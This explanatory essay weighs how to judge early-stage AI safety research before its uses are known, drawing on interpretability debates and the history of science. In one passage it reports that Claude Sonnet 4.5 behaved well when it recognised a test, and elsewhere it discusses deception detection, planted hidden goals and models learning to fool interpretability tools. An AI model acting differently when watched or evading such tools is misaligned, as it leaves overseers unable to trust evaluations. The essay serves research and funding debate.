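# How to judge early-stage AI safety research before anyone can say what it will be used for

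## The problem of judging research that has no nameable use

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it concerns systems more capable than today's, so funders and researchers often have to choose among projects before anyone can say how the results could be used.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to work out everything that happens inside an AI model. The team would instead pick problems by how directly a solution would help artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) turn out well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied under the post that for the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to lay out in advance a path from the research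 to that outcome.

If Ngo is right, a funder who asks every applicant for a path to impact will reject some of the most important applications. But never asking for one will mean paying for a lot of absorbing work that produces nothing useful, if the DeepMind team is right.

### Interpretability, sparse autoencoders and steering

Most of the examples in this debate come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A neural network is a program made of many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. For each input, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer before it produces an answer. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following, so its developers can see what it does without knowing why. The most ambitious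 version of mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network almost completely and explain the whole mechanism in terms a person can follow.

Reading a network one neuron at a time reveals little, because networks store concepts in combinations of neurons. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Ten thousand neurons with one meaning each can hold ten thousand concepts, but they form about 50 million pairs, as well as larger combinations. Researchers call storing concepts this way superposition, and it leaves far too many combinations for people to map by hand.

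A sparse autoencoder is a tool for doing the mapping automatically. It is a second, smaller network that takes in a list of activations, x, and re-expresses it as a longer list of features, f, nearly all of them zero. From those few active features it must rebuild the original list as closely as it can. Training pushes down the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then collect the inputs that switch a given feature on and look for what those inputs have in common. In one artificially simple model with 512 neurons they found a feature that represented God. Nothing in the formula rewards meaning, though. It rewards short and accurate descriptions, and the hope is that these will also turn out to be readable.

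Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. In the simplest method, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one trait, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and uses the difference, v, as the direction for that trait. In later runs, the researcher replaces the activations h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The weights stay unchanged, which *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, includes in its definition of steering.

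Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used steering when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, acting against what its developers intend) had dropped to 0% on the company's existing tests, because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from the model's activations. The misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues. The researchers needed only one pair of prompts, and they understood very little of what else was going on inside the model.

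### Early-stage research and its payoff

The audit is an example of a *payoff*. A payoff is the use of a result in a deployed product, a treatment or a safety procedure, either directly or through later work that used the result. Citations and prizes do not count as payoffs.

*Early-stage research* is work whose methods and questions are still forming, so nobody can yet describe its results or their uses. Sparse autoencoders were at this stage in early 2024. The DeepMind team could measure how well an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations, but could not say how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. A project that tries a known steering method on a new model is not early-stage, even if it is small and recent, because everyone involved knows what a result would look like.

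*Open-ended research* follows curiosity about a phenomenon, with no use named in advance. In one well-known case, researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal model of the board, and by intervening on that model they confirmed that the network relied on it for its predictions. Open-ended work is often early-stage too, but very early-stage work can also have a clear purpose, such as finding ways to catch lies in a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

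A *theory of impact*, often called a theory of change, is a stated chain of steps from a research result to a reduction in harm. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists one for each agenda. In its entry for the kind of work the DeepMind team does, researchers apply interpretability skills to concrete problems, this leads to tools for monitoring and controlling models, and those tools catch problems such as hidden goals. The entry for steering consists mostly of assumptions, such as that models will find deception hard and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. A funder who checks only whether a theory of impact is given would score the two entries the same.

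An *end-state plan* is a theory of impact that starts from a description of the finished solution and works back to today's tasks. Nanda gives a typical example from interpretability, in which the finished solution is to reverse-engineer a model so fully that researchers can be sure it contains no deception. That requires a complete list of the model's parts, so researchers now need better methods for taking models apart.

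A *proxy task* is a measurable task on today's systems that researchers choose because success on it should indicate progress toward their real aim. In one proxy task that the DeepMind team recommends, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The real aim is to discover a future model's goal when nobody has planted it.

### Three signals a judge might look for

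Since the payoff lies in the future, a judge has to go by features of the project that are visible at the start. Three candidates came up in an argument over *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay that goes through some twenty proposed theories of impact for interpretability and finds nearly all of them unconvincing. Ngo objected in the comments that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Asked what would be better, Ngo recommended "deep problems demonstrating fascinating phenomena", especially where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality, and complained that safety researchers rely too much on working backwards from the end states they want.

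One possible signal is a fascinating phenomenon that researchers can already observe but cannot explain, like the board inside the Othello network. It suggests that there is something to find out, though nobody may ever need to know it. An end-state plan addresses that need, but somebody has to write it before the results exist. With rapid empirical feedback, experiments can show researchers within days or weeks that they are wrong. This protects them from fooling themselves but doesn't guarantee that the question was worth asking.

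Feedback from reality is the one signal that both sides of the 2025 disagreement want, but they disagree about what else a project needs. Ngo also looks for a fascinating phenomenon. The DeepMind team looks for a theory of impact, which supplies the goal that a proxy task stands in for, although the team also leaves room for short periods of curiosity-driven work.

### Understanding and use are separate questions

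Research can seek both general understanding and practical use. The political scientist Donald Stokes argued this in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), challenging Vannevar Bush's report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which shaped the US government's dealings with science after the Second World War. The report drew a sharp line between basic and applied research, which put curiosity and usefulness at opposite ends of one scale. Stokes asked separately whether a search for general understanding inspires the work and whether some practical use does. The answers are independent, which gives four cells.

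| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks general understanding** | Niels Bohr | Louis Pasteur |
| **Does not seek it** | (no name) | Thomas Edison |

Pasteur's work doesn't fit on a single scale from basic to applied research. Stokes, quoted in Education Week (2003), points out that all of Pasteur's later studies were applied, and that he founded a new branch of science while doing them. This work led to germ theory, which in turn led to vaccines and antiseptic routines in hospitals.

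Stokes ranked no cell above the others. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, shows that many readers have misread him as saying everyone should work in Pasteur's cell. Some later authors added arrows pointing at Pasteur that Stokes never drew. A second diagram in Stokes's book shows research moving between the cells in both directions. In Klahr's examples, solid-state physics eventually led to the mobile phone, and practical problems with Edison's power networks eventually led to abstract mathematics.

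Stokes left one cell unnamed, for the systematic study of particular things with neither a general theory nor a use in view. His example was a field guide to North American birds. Some interpretability work may belong in this cell. One participant in the 2023 discussion described interpretability as essentially collecting interesting data points. Ngo answered that this would be fair if the field only found mechanisms for recognising particular objects, but that its most promising findings, including superposition, were more fundamental. In Stokes's terms, they were arguing about whether interpretability is basic research like Bohr's or belongs with the bird guide. A funder faces the same question when judging a proposal to catalogue a model's features.

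Two of the three signals roughly match Stokes's questions. A fascinating phenomenon corresponds to the search for understanding, and an end-state plan corresponds to the consideration of use. Feedback is independent of both, since work in any of the four cells can have quick or slow experiments. A single project can therefore show all three signals. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had a strange phenomenon (a model that behaved better because it noticed the test), a clear goal (make models stop acting differently when tested) and a number that would move if the method worked. When a project with several signals succeeds, supporters of each signal can cite it as evidence, but the success alone doesn't show which signal a funder should have used.

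### When a few projects produce most of the value

Counting how often each kind of project paid off and taking the average could still mislead badly if payoffs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large payoffs make up much of the total.

Suppose cautious projects each return 1.5 units of value, while risky projects return 600 units one time in 200 and nothing otherwise. The risky projects' true average is 3 units, twice that of the cautious ones. But a funder who backs 100 risky projects has a 61% chance of seeing no success at all, and will then conclude that they are worthless. If exactly one succeeds, the measured average is 6, double the true value, and no measured average between 0 and 6 is possible. To estimate the average to within about 20%, the funder would need about 5,000 risky projects, and a young field does not have that many finished projects with known outcomes.

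A signal can be useful even if almost every project that carries it fails. Using the same numbers, suppose a feature is four times as common among risky projects that will succeed as among those that will fail. A project with that feature has about a 1 in 50 chance of success, up from 1 in 200, which nearly quadruples its expected return. The signal's value depends on that ratio of four, and estimating it takes records of failures as well as successes. If every applicant has learned to supply a theory of impact, having one doesn't help a judge predict which projects will succeed.

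Success rates can also mislead. A rule that doubles the share of projects with some modest use still loses value overall if it screens out the rare project worth 600. Ngo fears this loss. Researchers disagree about whether payoffs in safety research are so uneven. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental approaches. To the extent that Shah is right, payoffs are more even and ordinary averages are more reliable.

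### How safety research may differ from other science

Most of the evidence about how research becomes useful comes from medicine, defence and industry. It may not apply to AI safety, for two reasons.

One problem is limited time. A safety finding has to arrive before the systems it concerns, whereas a physics finding can go unused for decades without losing value. Amodei, writing as the head of Anthropic in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, calls the progress of the technology inexorable. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a shift at Anthropic towards research likely to affect safety work even sooner, either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

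Results can also speed up dangerous capabilities, because knowledge of how a model works helps people who want to build a stronger one. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field partly by arguing that its findings have improved AI systems. For example, interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, the parts of a network that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and the discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the standard design for language models. A safety funder may have to count this as a harm, though in most sciences it would simply be a benefit, because faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for the other work the funder supports.

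## The case for open-ended research

Ngo claimed that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and also told the DeepMind team that researchers who keep trying to predict those uses become less likely to make such discoveries.

To support the claim about prediction, Ngo asks the reader to picture Newton or Darwin trying to work out how an understanding of mechanics or evolution would change the world, first with a finished theory and then before they had one. Newton could not have listed the uses of laws of motion he had not yet written down, and someone writing a research proposal is in roughly the same position.

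Ngo then imagines Newton or Darwin considering only plans that they thought would work within ten years, the DeepMind team's horizon. Ngo expects that this limit would have given them a sense of scarcity and tension. Ngo thinks important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths. A researcher who always asks which project has the most impact will drift away from deep questions, even if no funder ever rejects a proposal.

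Ngo thinks this has already happened to a generation of safety researchers, many of whom now look for ways to reduce the risk modestly rather than for the kind of understanding that might solve the problem. (Ngo later clarified that the DeepMind team was not the main target.) Ngo suggested that the habit of reasoning about impact might be one cause, but expected the full explanation to be more complicated.

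In an earlier comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ngo made a similar point, arguing that nobody could have described electricity's applications before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use. Electricity is a good example, but Galileo did try to justify astronomy that way. He offered the Spanish crown, and later the Dutch, a method of finding longitude at sea from the moons of Jupiter. The method never worked well aboard ship, and it was a tiny part of what astronomy and mechanics later made possible. So even when a discoverer can name a use, that use may be a bad guide to what the discovery is worth.

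### Flexner's stock of useless knowledge

The argument for open-ended research is much older than AI safety. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939), then head of the Institute for Advanced Study, recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman, who meant to devote his fortune to education in useful subjects, chose the radio pioneer Marconi. Flexner answered that Marconi's share was practically negligible because he had only added the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, neither with any thought of how they might be used.

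Flexner accepted that freeing researchers from the question of use would support some harmless cranks and waste some money. But he thought all the waste in the history of bacteriology was trivial compared with the benefits. His argument is a bet that a few very large successes will outweigh many projects that lead to nothing useful.

Not all of Flexner's examples fit his case for research done without thought of use. He lists Pasteur among scientists who, he says, could never have made their discoveries if the idea of use had filled their minds, but a few paragraphs later he describes Pasteur working on diseased grapevines and the problems of brewing. He also grants that Paul Ehrlich was seeking a treatment for syphilis when he found the drug salvarsan, and that Frederick Banting was seeking one for diabetes when he found insulin. His explanation is that these people drew on knowledge that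 others had gathered with no interest in its practical side.

The remaining claim is weaker than the one Flexner made to Eastman, but still important. Useful science builds on earlier knowledge, and a funder who pays only for the last step before an application adds nothing to it. A safety funder can accept this argument. Flexner's other argument, that a mathematical truth or a symphony needs no justification, doesn't help a funder whose money is meant to reduce harm.

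### Polanyi on who should choose the problems

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) tries to explain why directing research towards a use would fail. He compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, they can fit very few together. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each new piece shows everyone else what has become possible. Nobody knows the final picture, so nobody can plan the order of the steps. If a single authority gave the instructions, the group could act only on what one person can see.

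Polanyi had watched an attempt to plan research centrally. In 1945 a memorandum to the Royal Society asked it to list neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. Even the physicist who had signed the memorandum called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". One recommendation was for a strong school of analytic chemistry. It concerned Polanyi's own field, but nobody ever told him about it in Manchester.

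This is one episode, told by an opponent of the plan. It is evidence about who should choose research problems, but weaker evidence about why they should choose them. A helper at the jigsaw table who is free to pick any corner can still pick one because somebody needs it finished.

Polanyi bases his argument about use on a story from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme to name possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. The theory was forty years old, and neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, converting mass into energy as Einstein's equation describes. The story is a little unfair to forecasters, since the physicists then building the bomb in secret could have answered the question. But Polanyi adds that Einstein could not have answered it when he began, because a dozen or more major discoveries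 had to come first. In his view, science moves by unpredictable steps, and its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable" because they are incidental to those steps.

Polanyi wanted funders to follow the judgement of other scientists, not to pay for anything a scientist finds interesting. Scientists look for plausibility, originality and scientific value, which includes accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Polanyi measured originality by how much a result surprises other scientists, but a surprising result can still be too implausible to pursue, which is a caution for anyone who wants to fund fascinating phenomena. In 1947, for example, the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing astonishing amounts of energy to a metal wire. Polanyi writes that this, if true, would have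 been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault in the experiments but ignored them anyway, and they appear to have missed nothing.

His argument also does not cover industrial and government laboratories. He allowed that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency, and many safety researchers think they are in one.

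### Popper on predicting knowledge

Karl Popper gave the prediction claim a logical form in *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was historicism, the belief that scholars can discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course, as Marx tried to. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument as Popper condensed it:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
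2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

McDonough uses the example of Malthus, who predicted that population growth would cause mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

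Step 2 bears on research funding. A forecaster who predicted a discovery in full would have to state it, and so would already have made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper* gives a more general version, in which no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but it may still be possible to know what a discovery would be good for. A doctor in 1900 could not have described penicillin, but could easily have explained the use of a drug that killed bacteria without harming the patient. Popper accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", and a theory of impact can take the same form. For example, if researchers find a reliable way to detect lies in a model, developers can run it before release. Popper's argument is strong where nobody can yet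 specify the result they hope to find, which is true of much early-stage research, but not of all research whose results are unknown.

Popper's practical advice also goes against Ngo's position. Since nobody can foresee new knowledge, Popper wanted reformers to pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unwanted effects and correct them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this mirrors how he thought scientists should test theories. His approach looks more like working on the DeepMind team's proxy tasks than following curiosity wherever it leads.

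### Hot springs and odd repeats

Two episodes in microbiology show how indirect the route to a payoff can be.

Until the late 1960s biologists generally accepted that nothing could live above 60°C, according to *Hot Transcriptomics*, a review of research on heat-loving microbes. In 1969 Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze raised the limit to 75°C with microbes from the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, including a bacterium called *Thermus aquaticus*.

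In the 1980s, biochemists developed the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA in cycles. Each cycle heats the DNA almost to boiling to separate its two strands, then cools it so that short starter pieces can attach. An enzyme called a polymerase then builds a new partner for each strand. Every cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. The heat destroyed the polymerase first used, so researchers had to add more in every cycle. The polymerase from the bacterium *Thermus aquaticus* survives the heat, so a machine can run all the cycles unattended. *Complete Genome Sequence of Thermus aquaticus Y51MC23* credits the enzyme with tools that have revolutionised nearly every field of biology and medicine.

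The other episode began as a by-product. *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* recounts that in 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino, a new postdoctoral researcher at Osaka University, was studying a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. His group found repeated DNA sequences near the gene that did not code for any protein. The repeats drew little interest at the time, according to *From Origin to the Present*, a history of CRISPR technology. In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, found similar repeats in a microbe that lives in very salty water. He searched the literature by hand and found the Osaka group's paper. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* dates the reports from Mojica's group to 1993 and 1995, when the significance of the repeats was still unknown.

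*CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* dates the later steps:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The repeats get the name that became CRISPR |
| 2005 | Researchers notice that the stretches between the repeats match the DNA of viruses, which suggests a defence against infection |
| 2007 | Barrangou and colleagues show that altering these sequences changes a bacterium's resistance to particular viruses |
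| 2012 | Jinek and colleagues show that a single guide molecule can direct the system to a chosen piece of DNA, and propose it for editing genes |

Regulators have since approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that relies on CRISPR. Nobody could have put that in a proposal in 1987.

Both histories support the claim about prediction, but they are less clear about what a funder should have done. Ishino's project was an ordinary study of one gene. It mattered because his group published an odd finding and somebody else later followed it up. That is a reason to let researchers pursue surprises in any project, including one with a practical aim. The researchers behind the later steps often had a use in mind. Barrangou, for example, worked for Danisco, which sold bacterial cultures to dairies, where viruses can ruin a batch.

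It is also hard to say how much would have been lost without the early work. *The Thermococcales as a model system* points out that many descriptions of microbes in extreme environments came before Brock's, and other researchers later isolated *Thermus* strains from hot water heaters. Once PCR existed, biochemists knew what kind of enzyme they needed and could have looked for it in hot places. Brock and Freeze surely saved them time, but the histories don't show whether it was one year or twenty.

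### A maze in which aiming at the goal fails

Researchers can rerun a computer search under different rules, which they can't do with the history of research funding. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested whether a search can reach a goal more often when it isn't guided by that goal.

Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and breeds new candidates from the high scorers with small random changes. Each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot through a maze. Normally the score measures progress, in this case how close the robot finished to the exit. But the maze had dead ends that ran towards the exit. Robots that entered them scored well, so the algorithm bred from those robots and discarded the ones that had started along the longer route out. Lehman and Stanley call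 such a problem deceptive. Their everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull. You escape by pushing your fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

Novelty search keeps the algorithm and replaces the score. A robot now scores well for doing something that earlier robots have not done:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here x is the new robot's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of past ones. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the spot where it finishes, and dist is the squared distance between two spots. A robot gets a high score for finishing in an empty region rather than a crowded corner, and if its score passes a threshold, the algorithm adds its behaviour to the archive. As the dead ends fill up, the only way left to score well is to get past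 them. The exit doesn't affect the scores, and the program checks whether a robot has reached it only to determine when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with scoring by distance to the exit, and on the two enclosed mazes also with scores assigned at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Guided by the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
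| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the hard maze, aiming at the exit worked no better than chance. On the medium maze it always worked, but took about three times as many trials as novelty search. Novelty search also did better on a different task, in which a two-legged robot had to learn to walk. Its robots covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots rewarded for distance.

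So a search can succeed without a measure of progress in cases where a sensible measure leads it into a dead end. But *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the mazes as deceptive by design and as a metaphor for search, so the experiment can't show how often real research problems are deceptive in the same way. It was also easy to run many trials. Novelty search needed about 35,000 on average to solve the hard maze, and no safety funder can pay for that many projects.

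In the more important test, two of the maze's walls were missing, so a robot could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search nearly always failed there, and its small lead over the goal-guided search was not statistically significant. A field looks a lot like this open maze when researchers can produce new findings forever, such as one more catalogue of a model's features. As one remedy, Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet some minimal condition. A funder could do the same by asking that a project bear on how neural networks work and leaving the rest to the researcher.

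The goal also influenced how Lehman and Stanley described each robot. They used its final position because the task was to reach a particular place. When they used only its distance from the exit, so that robots in different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Someone who knew the goal had to choose which differences counted. A funder makes the same kind of choice by supporting curiosity-driven research on neural networks but not on an unrelated subject such as beetles.

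Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. They suggest using it to find a rough solution, then using the goal to refine that solution. PCR and CRISPR developed in a similar way.

### From unforeseen breakthroughs to a funding rule

Even if all these authors are right that most breakthroughs came from work with no nameable use, it doesn't follow that a funder should stop asking for one.

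Suppose a field has 10,000 projects, and nobody can name a use for 9,000 of them at the start. Twenty projects turn into breakthroughs, and 18 of those come from the 9,000. A historian would correctly report that 90% of the breakthroughs were unforeseen, but this is because 90% of the projects had no nameable use. The breakthrough rate was 0.2% in both groups (18 of 9,000 and 2 of 1,000), so knowing whether a project had a nameable use would not have helped anyone pick a winner.

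The same 20 breakthroughs could support opposite funding policies, depending on how many projects of each kind were behind them. If 5,000 projects had no nameable use, they succeeded 0.36% of the time and the rest 0.04%, so a funder should strongly prefer projects with no nameable use. If 9,800 had none, they succeeded 0.18% of the time and the remaining 200 succeeded 1% of the time, so a funder should insist on a use. The historian's book would be the same in every case. Only a count of the failures would distinguish these cases, and neither Flexner nor Polanyi gave one. Tracing studies start from successes, so they don't count the failures either.

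If projects that can name a use succeed as often as those that can't, requiring one reduces the expected number of breakthroughs only when a funder has money for more projects than qualify. Suppose 1,000 projects qualify. A funder with money for 1,000 projects can expect two breakthroughs whether it requires a use or picks projects at random. A funder with money for 5,000 can expect ten without the requirement but only two with it, because it can fund only the 1,000 that qualify.

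Defenders of open-ended research can fairly reply that the example counts every breakthrough as equal, when the unforeseen ones may be far larger. If each of the 18 unforeseen breakthroughs is worth 100 units and each of the two foreseen ones is worth 10, projects with no nameable use return 0.2 units on average and the rest return 0.02, although both kinds succeed equally often. One reason to expect some difference of this kind is that people can already imagine a use they can name in advance, while a discovery like electricity changes what they can imagine. But insulin had an obvious use from the start and was a large success. There are too few breakthroughs to compare for anyone to settle the matter by measurement.

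The other reply is that demanding a use changes which questions people ask. Applicants read the rules before they choose a topic, so the 10,000 projects may not stay fixed as the example assumes. Suppose the funder insists on a use, all 9,000 researchers without one switch to questions that have one, and their new projects succeed half as often as the old ones would have. The field would then get 11 breakthroughs instead of 20. With no projects of the old kind left for comparison, the loss would be very hard to detect. This is Ngo's claim about what impact reasoning does to researchers, and the 0.2% figures don't affect it.

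The reply lacks evidence. Ngo offered an example from AI itself: researchers in the field's first few decades tried to understand cognition, and deep learning researchers then put that aside in favour of results that were easier to measure. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make such a story fit afterwards, and another commenter objected that curiosity had also helped to produce dangerous AI. The example also supports both sides, because the researchers who pursued measurable results built the systems that work but ended up with little understanding of them.

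Flexner tells a story about work that a demand for a use might have prevented. As a student in Strasbourg, Paul Ehrlich neglected his assigned dissection and sat for hours at a microscope, his desk covered in spots of coloured dye. When his professor, Wilhelm von Waldeyer, asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things, and Waldeyer told him to carry on. The dyes led to methods for telling bacteria apart and for examining blood, which thousands of hospitals were using every day by 1939. Ehrlich could not have named these uses when Waldeyer asked. Waldeyer did have some reason to let him continue, since he could see how absorbed Ehrlich was and thought him unusually able. Flexner doesn't say how many other absorbed students Waldeyer left alone, or what became of their work.

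## The case for demanding a concrete theory of impact

Waldeyer had only one absorbed student to leave alone, but a safety funder gets applications from many absorbed people and can't fund them all. It therefore seems reasonable to ask each applicant how their work would reduce risk.

People who demand a concrete theory of impact apply different tests, and a project can easily pass one and fail another. Some want a plausible chain of steps from the project to lower risk, and will accept any chain that survives scrutiny. Others want the project to take on the hardest unsolved part of the problem, because they think progress elsewhere won't matter.

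### Segerie's objections to interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* to criticise *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a list of 19 entries that Nanda published in 2022. The proposed uses include auditing a model before release, checking it for deception and predicting what future systems will do. Another entry raises the possibility that interpretability needs no theory of impact, because understanding a black box would almost certainly help. When a small discussion group rated the entries, that one came fifteenth.

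Segerie takes a theory of impact, works out what it would require, and looks for a simpler way to do the same job. Nanda's example for prediction was induction heads, which appear quite suddenly during training and show that a model can gain an ability quickly. Segerie answers that nobody had to look inside the model to learn this. Researchers were already tracking its errors during training and testing whether it could copy a random string. Both measurements showed the jump, which interpretability explained afterwards.

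Segerie cites an eight-level ladder of interpretability by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, on which only the top two levels would help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two in 2023. Better tools might not be enough. Hubinger points out that a model could be ready to deceive people without having any thoughts about deception for an inspector to find, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for what to do if it woke up in a jungle. Individual features are also hard to judge, since one that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the model is dangerous or only that it recognises guns.

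Segerie expected ordinary prompting to expose deception sooner than interpretability would, and listed other work that looked more promising, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and technical work to support regulation. This comparison is a large part of the argument, because even a decent theory of impact may not justify another interpretability project when so many people already work on the topic. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for people entering the field, were about interpretability.

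Spelling out a chain can also show how much is missing from it. In a comment on the essay, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated what mechanistic interpretability would need to achieve before it could answer a question such as whether a model is deceiving its developers. Researchers would have to explain about 90% of what training had put into each randomly chosen part of the model. For a model with a trillion weights, the full explanation would fill at least 200,000 pages. Existing explanations fell far short of this, even though researchers had chosen which parts to explain. Greenblatt thought methods that start from a model's overall behaviour had a clearer path to being useful.

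Some of Segerie's objections apply to much more than interpretability. Segerie worried that interpretability results would also help people build more capable systems, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool would learn to fool it. Shah replied that both worries apply to any technique for building aligned models, so a funder who rejects interpretability because of them should reject most of the field. Another commenter, Abram Demski, said that much of the essay shows only that existing work is unimpressive, and that researchers can do better. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, points out that a critic who rejects all interpretability work has to show that it fails to make a noticeable difference in the vast majority of plausible worlds.

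Around the start of 2025, Segerie reread the essay and graded its claims. Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. But sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, and Segerie now thought the essay had been overconfident in treating control through a model's internal activity as little more than a new kind of prompting. Segerie also thought the fear that publishing interpretability research would greatly speed up capabilities was probably wrong, and had become more sympathetic to exploratory work that might provide tools nobody can yet describe.

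Later that year, Anthropic used steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Auditing a trained model was on Nanda's 2022 list, while Segerie had doubted that steering would change much. A funder who treated Segerie's verdicts as final in 2023 would have turned down work that proved useful two years later. But the audit didn't require anything close to Greenblatt's 200,000 pages, so it does little to support the more ambitious theories that Segerie criticized. Segerie was right to ask for concrete theories of impact, but too confident about which ones would fail.

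### Hendrycks on fifteen years of results

Near the end of the essay, Segerie advises readers to ask what Dan Hendrycks would do, and adds that Hendrycks is not doing interpretability. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had doubted interpretability for years. In 2021 he and three co-authors published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a survey of promising research areas that left out interpretability because of these doubts. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) then complained in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that AI research lacked a systematic discussion of how to manage unlikely but extreme risks, and offered researchers a guide to analysing them.

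By 2025, Hendrycks was arguing from the field's record as well as from theory. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) begin by pointing out that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could have built a far simpler model. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

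This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model, but a weaker one against trying to explain one useful thing about it. The Sonnet audit needed a single direction in the model's activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this kind of work and recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns across many neurons and includes steering. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the recommendation, but the audit counts in its favour.

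Hendrycks and Hiscott then list techniques that caused excitement and later disappointed. One is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. In 2020 researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps can't have shown much of what the network had learned. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that handled one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those components did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and want its support to depend on its track record.

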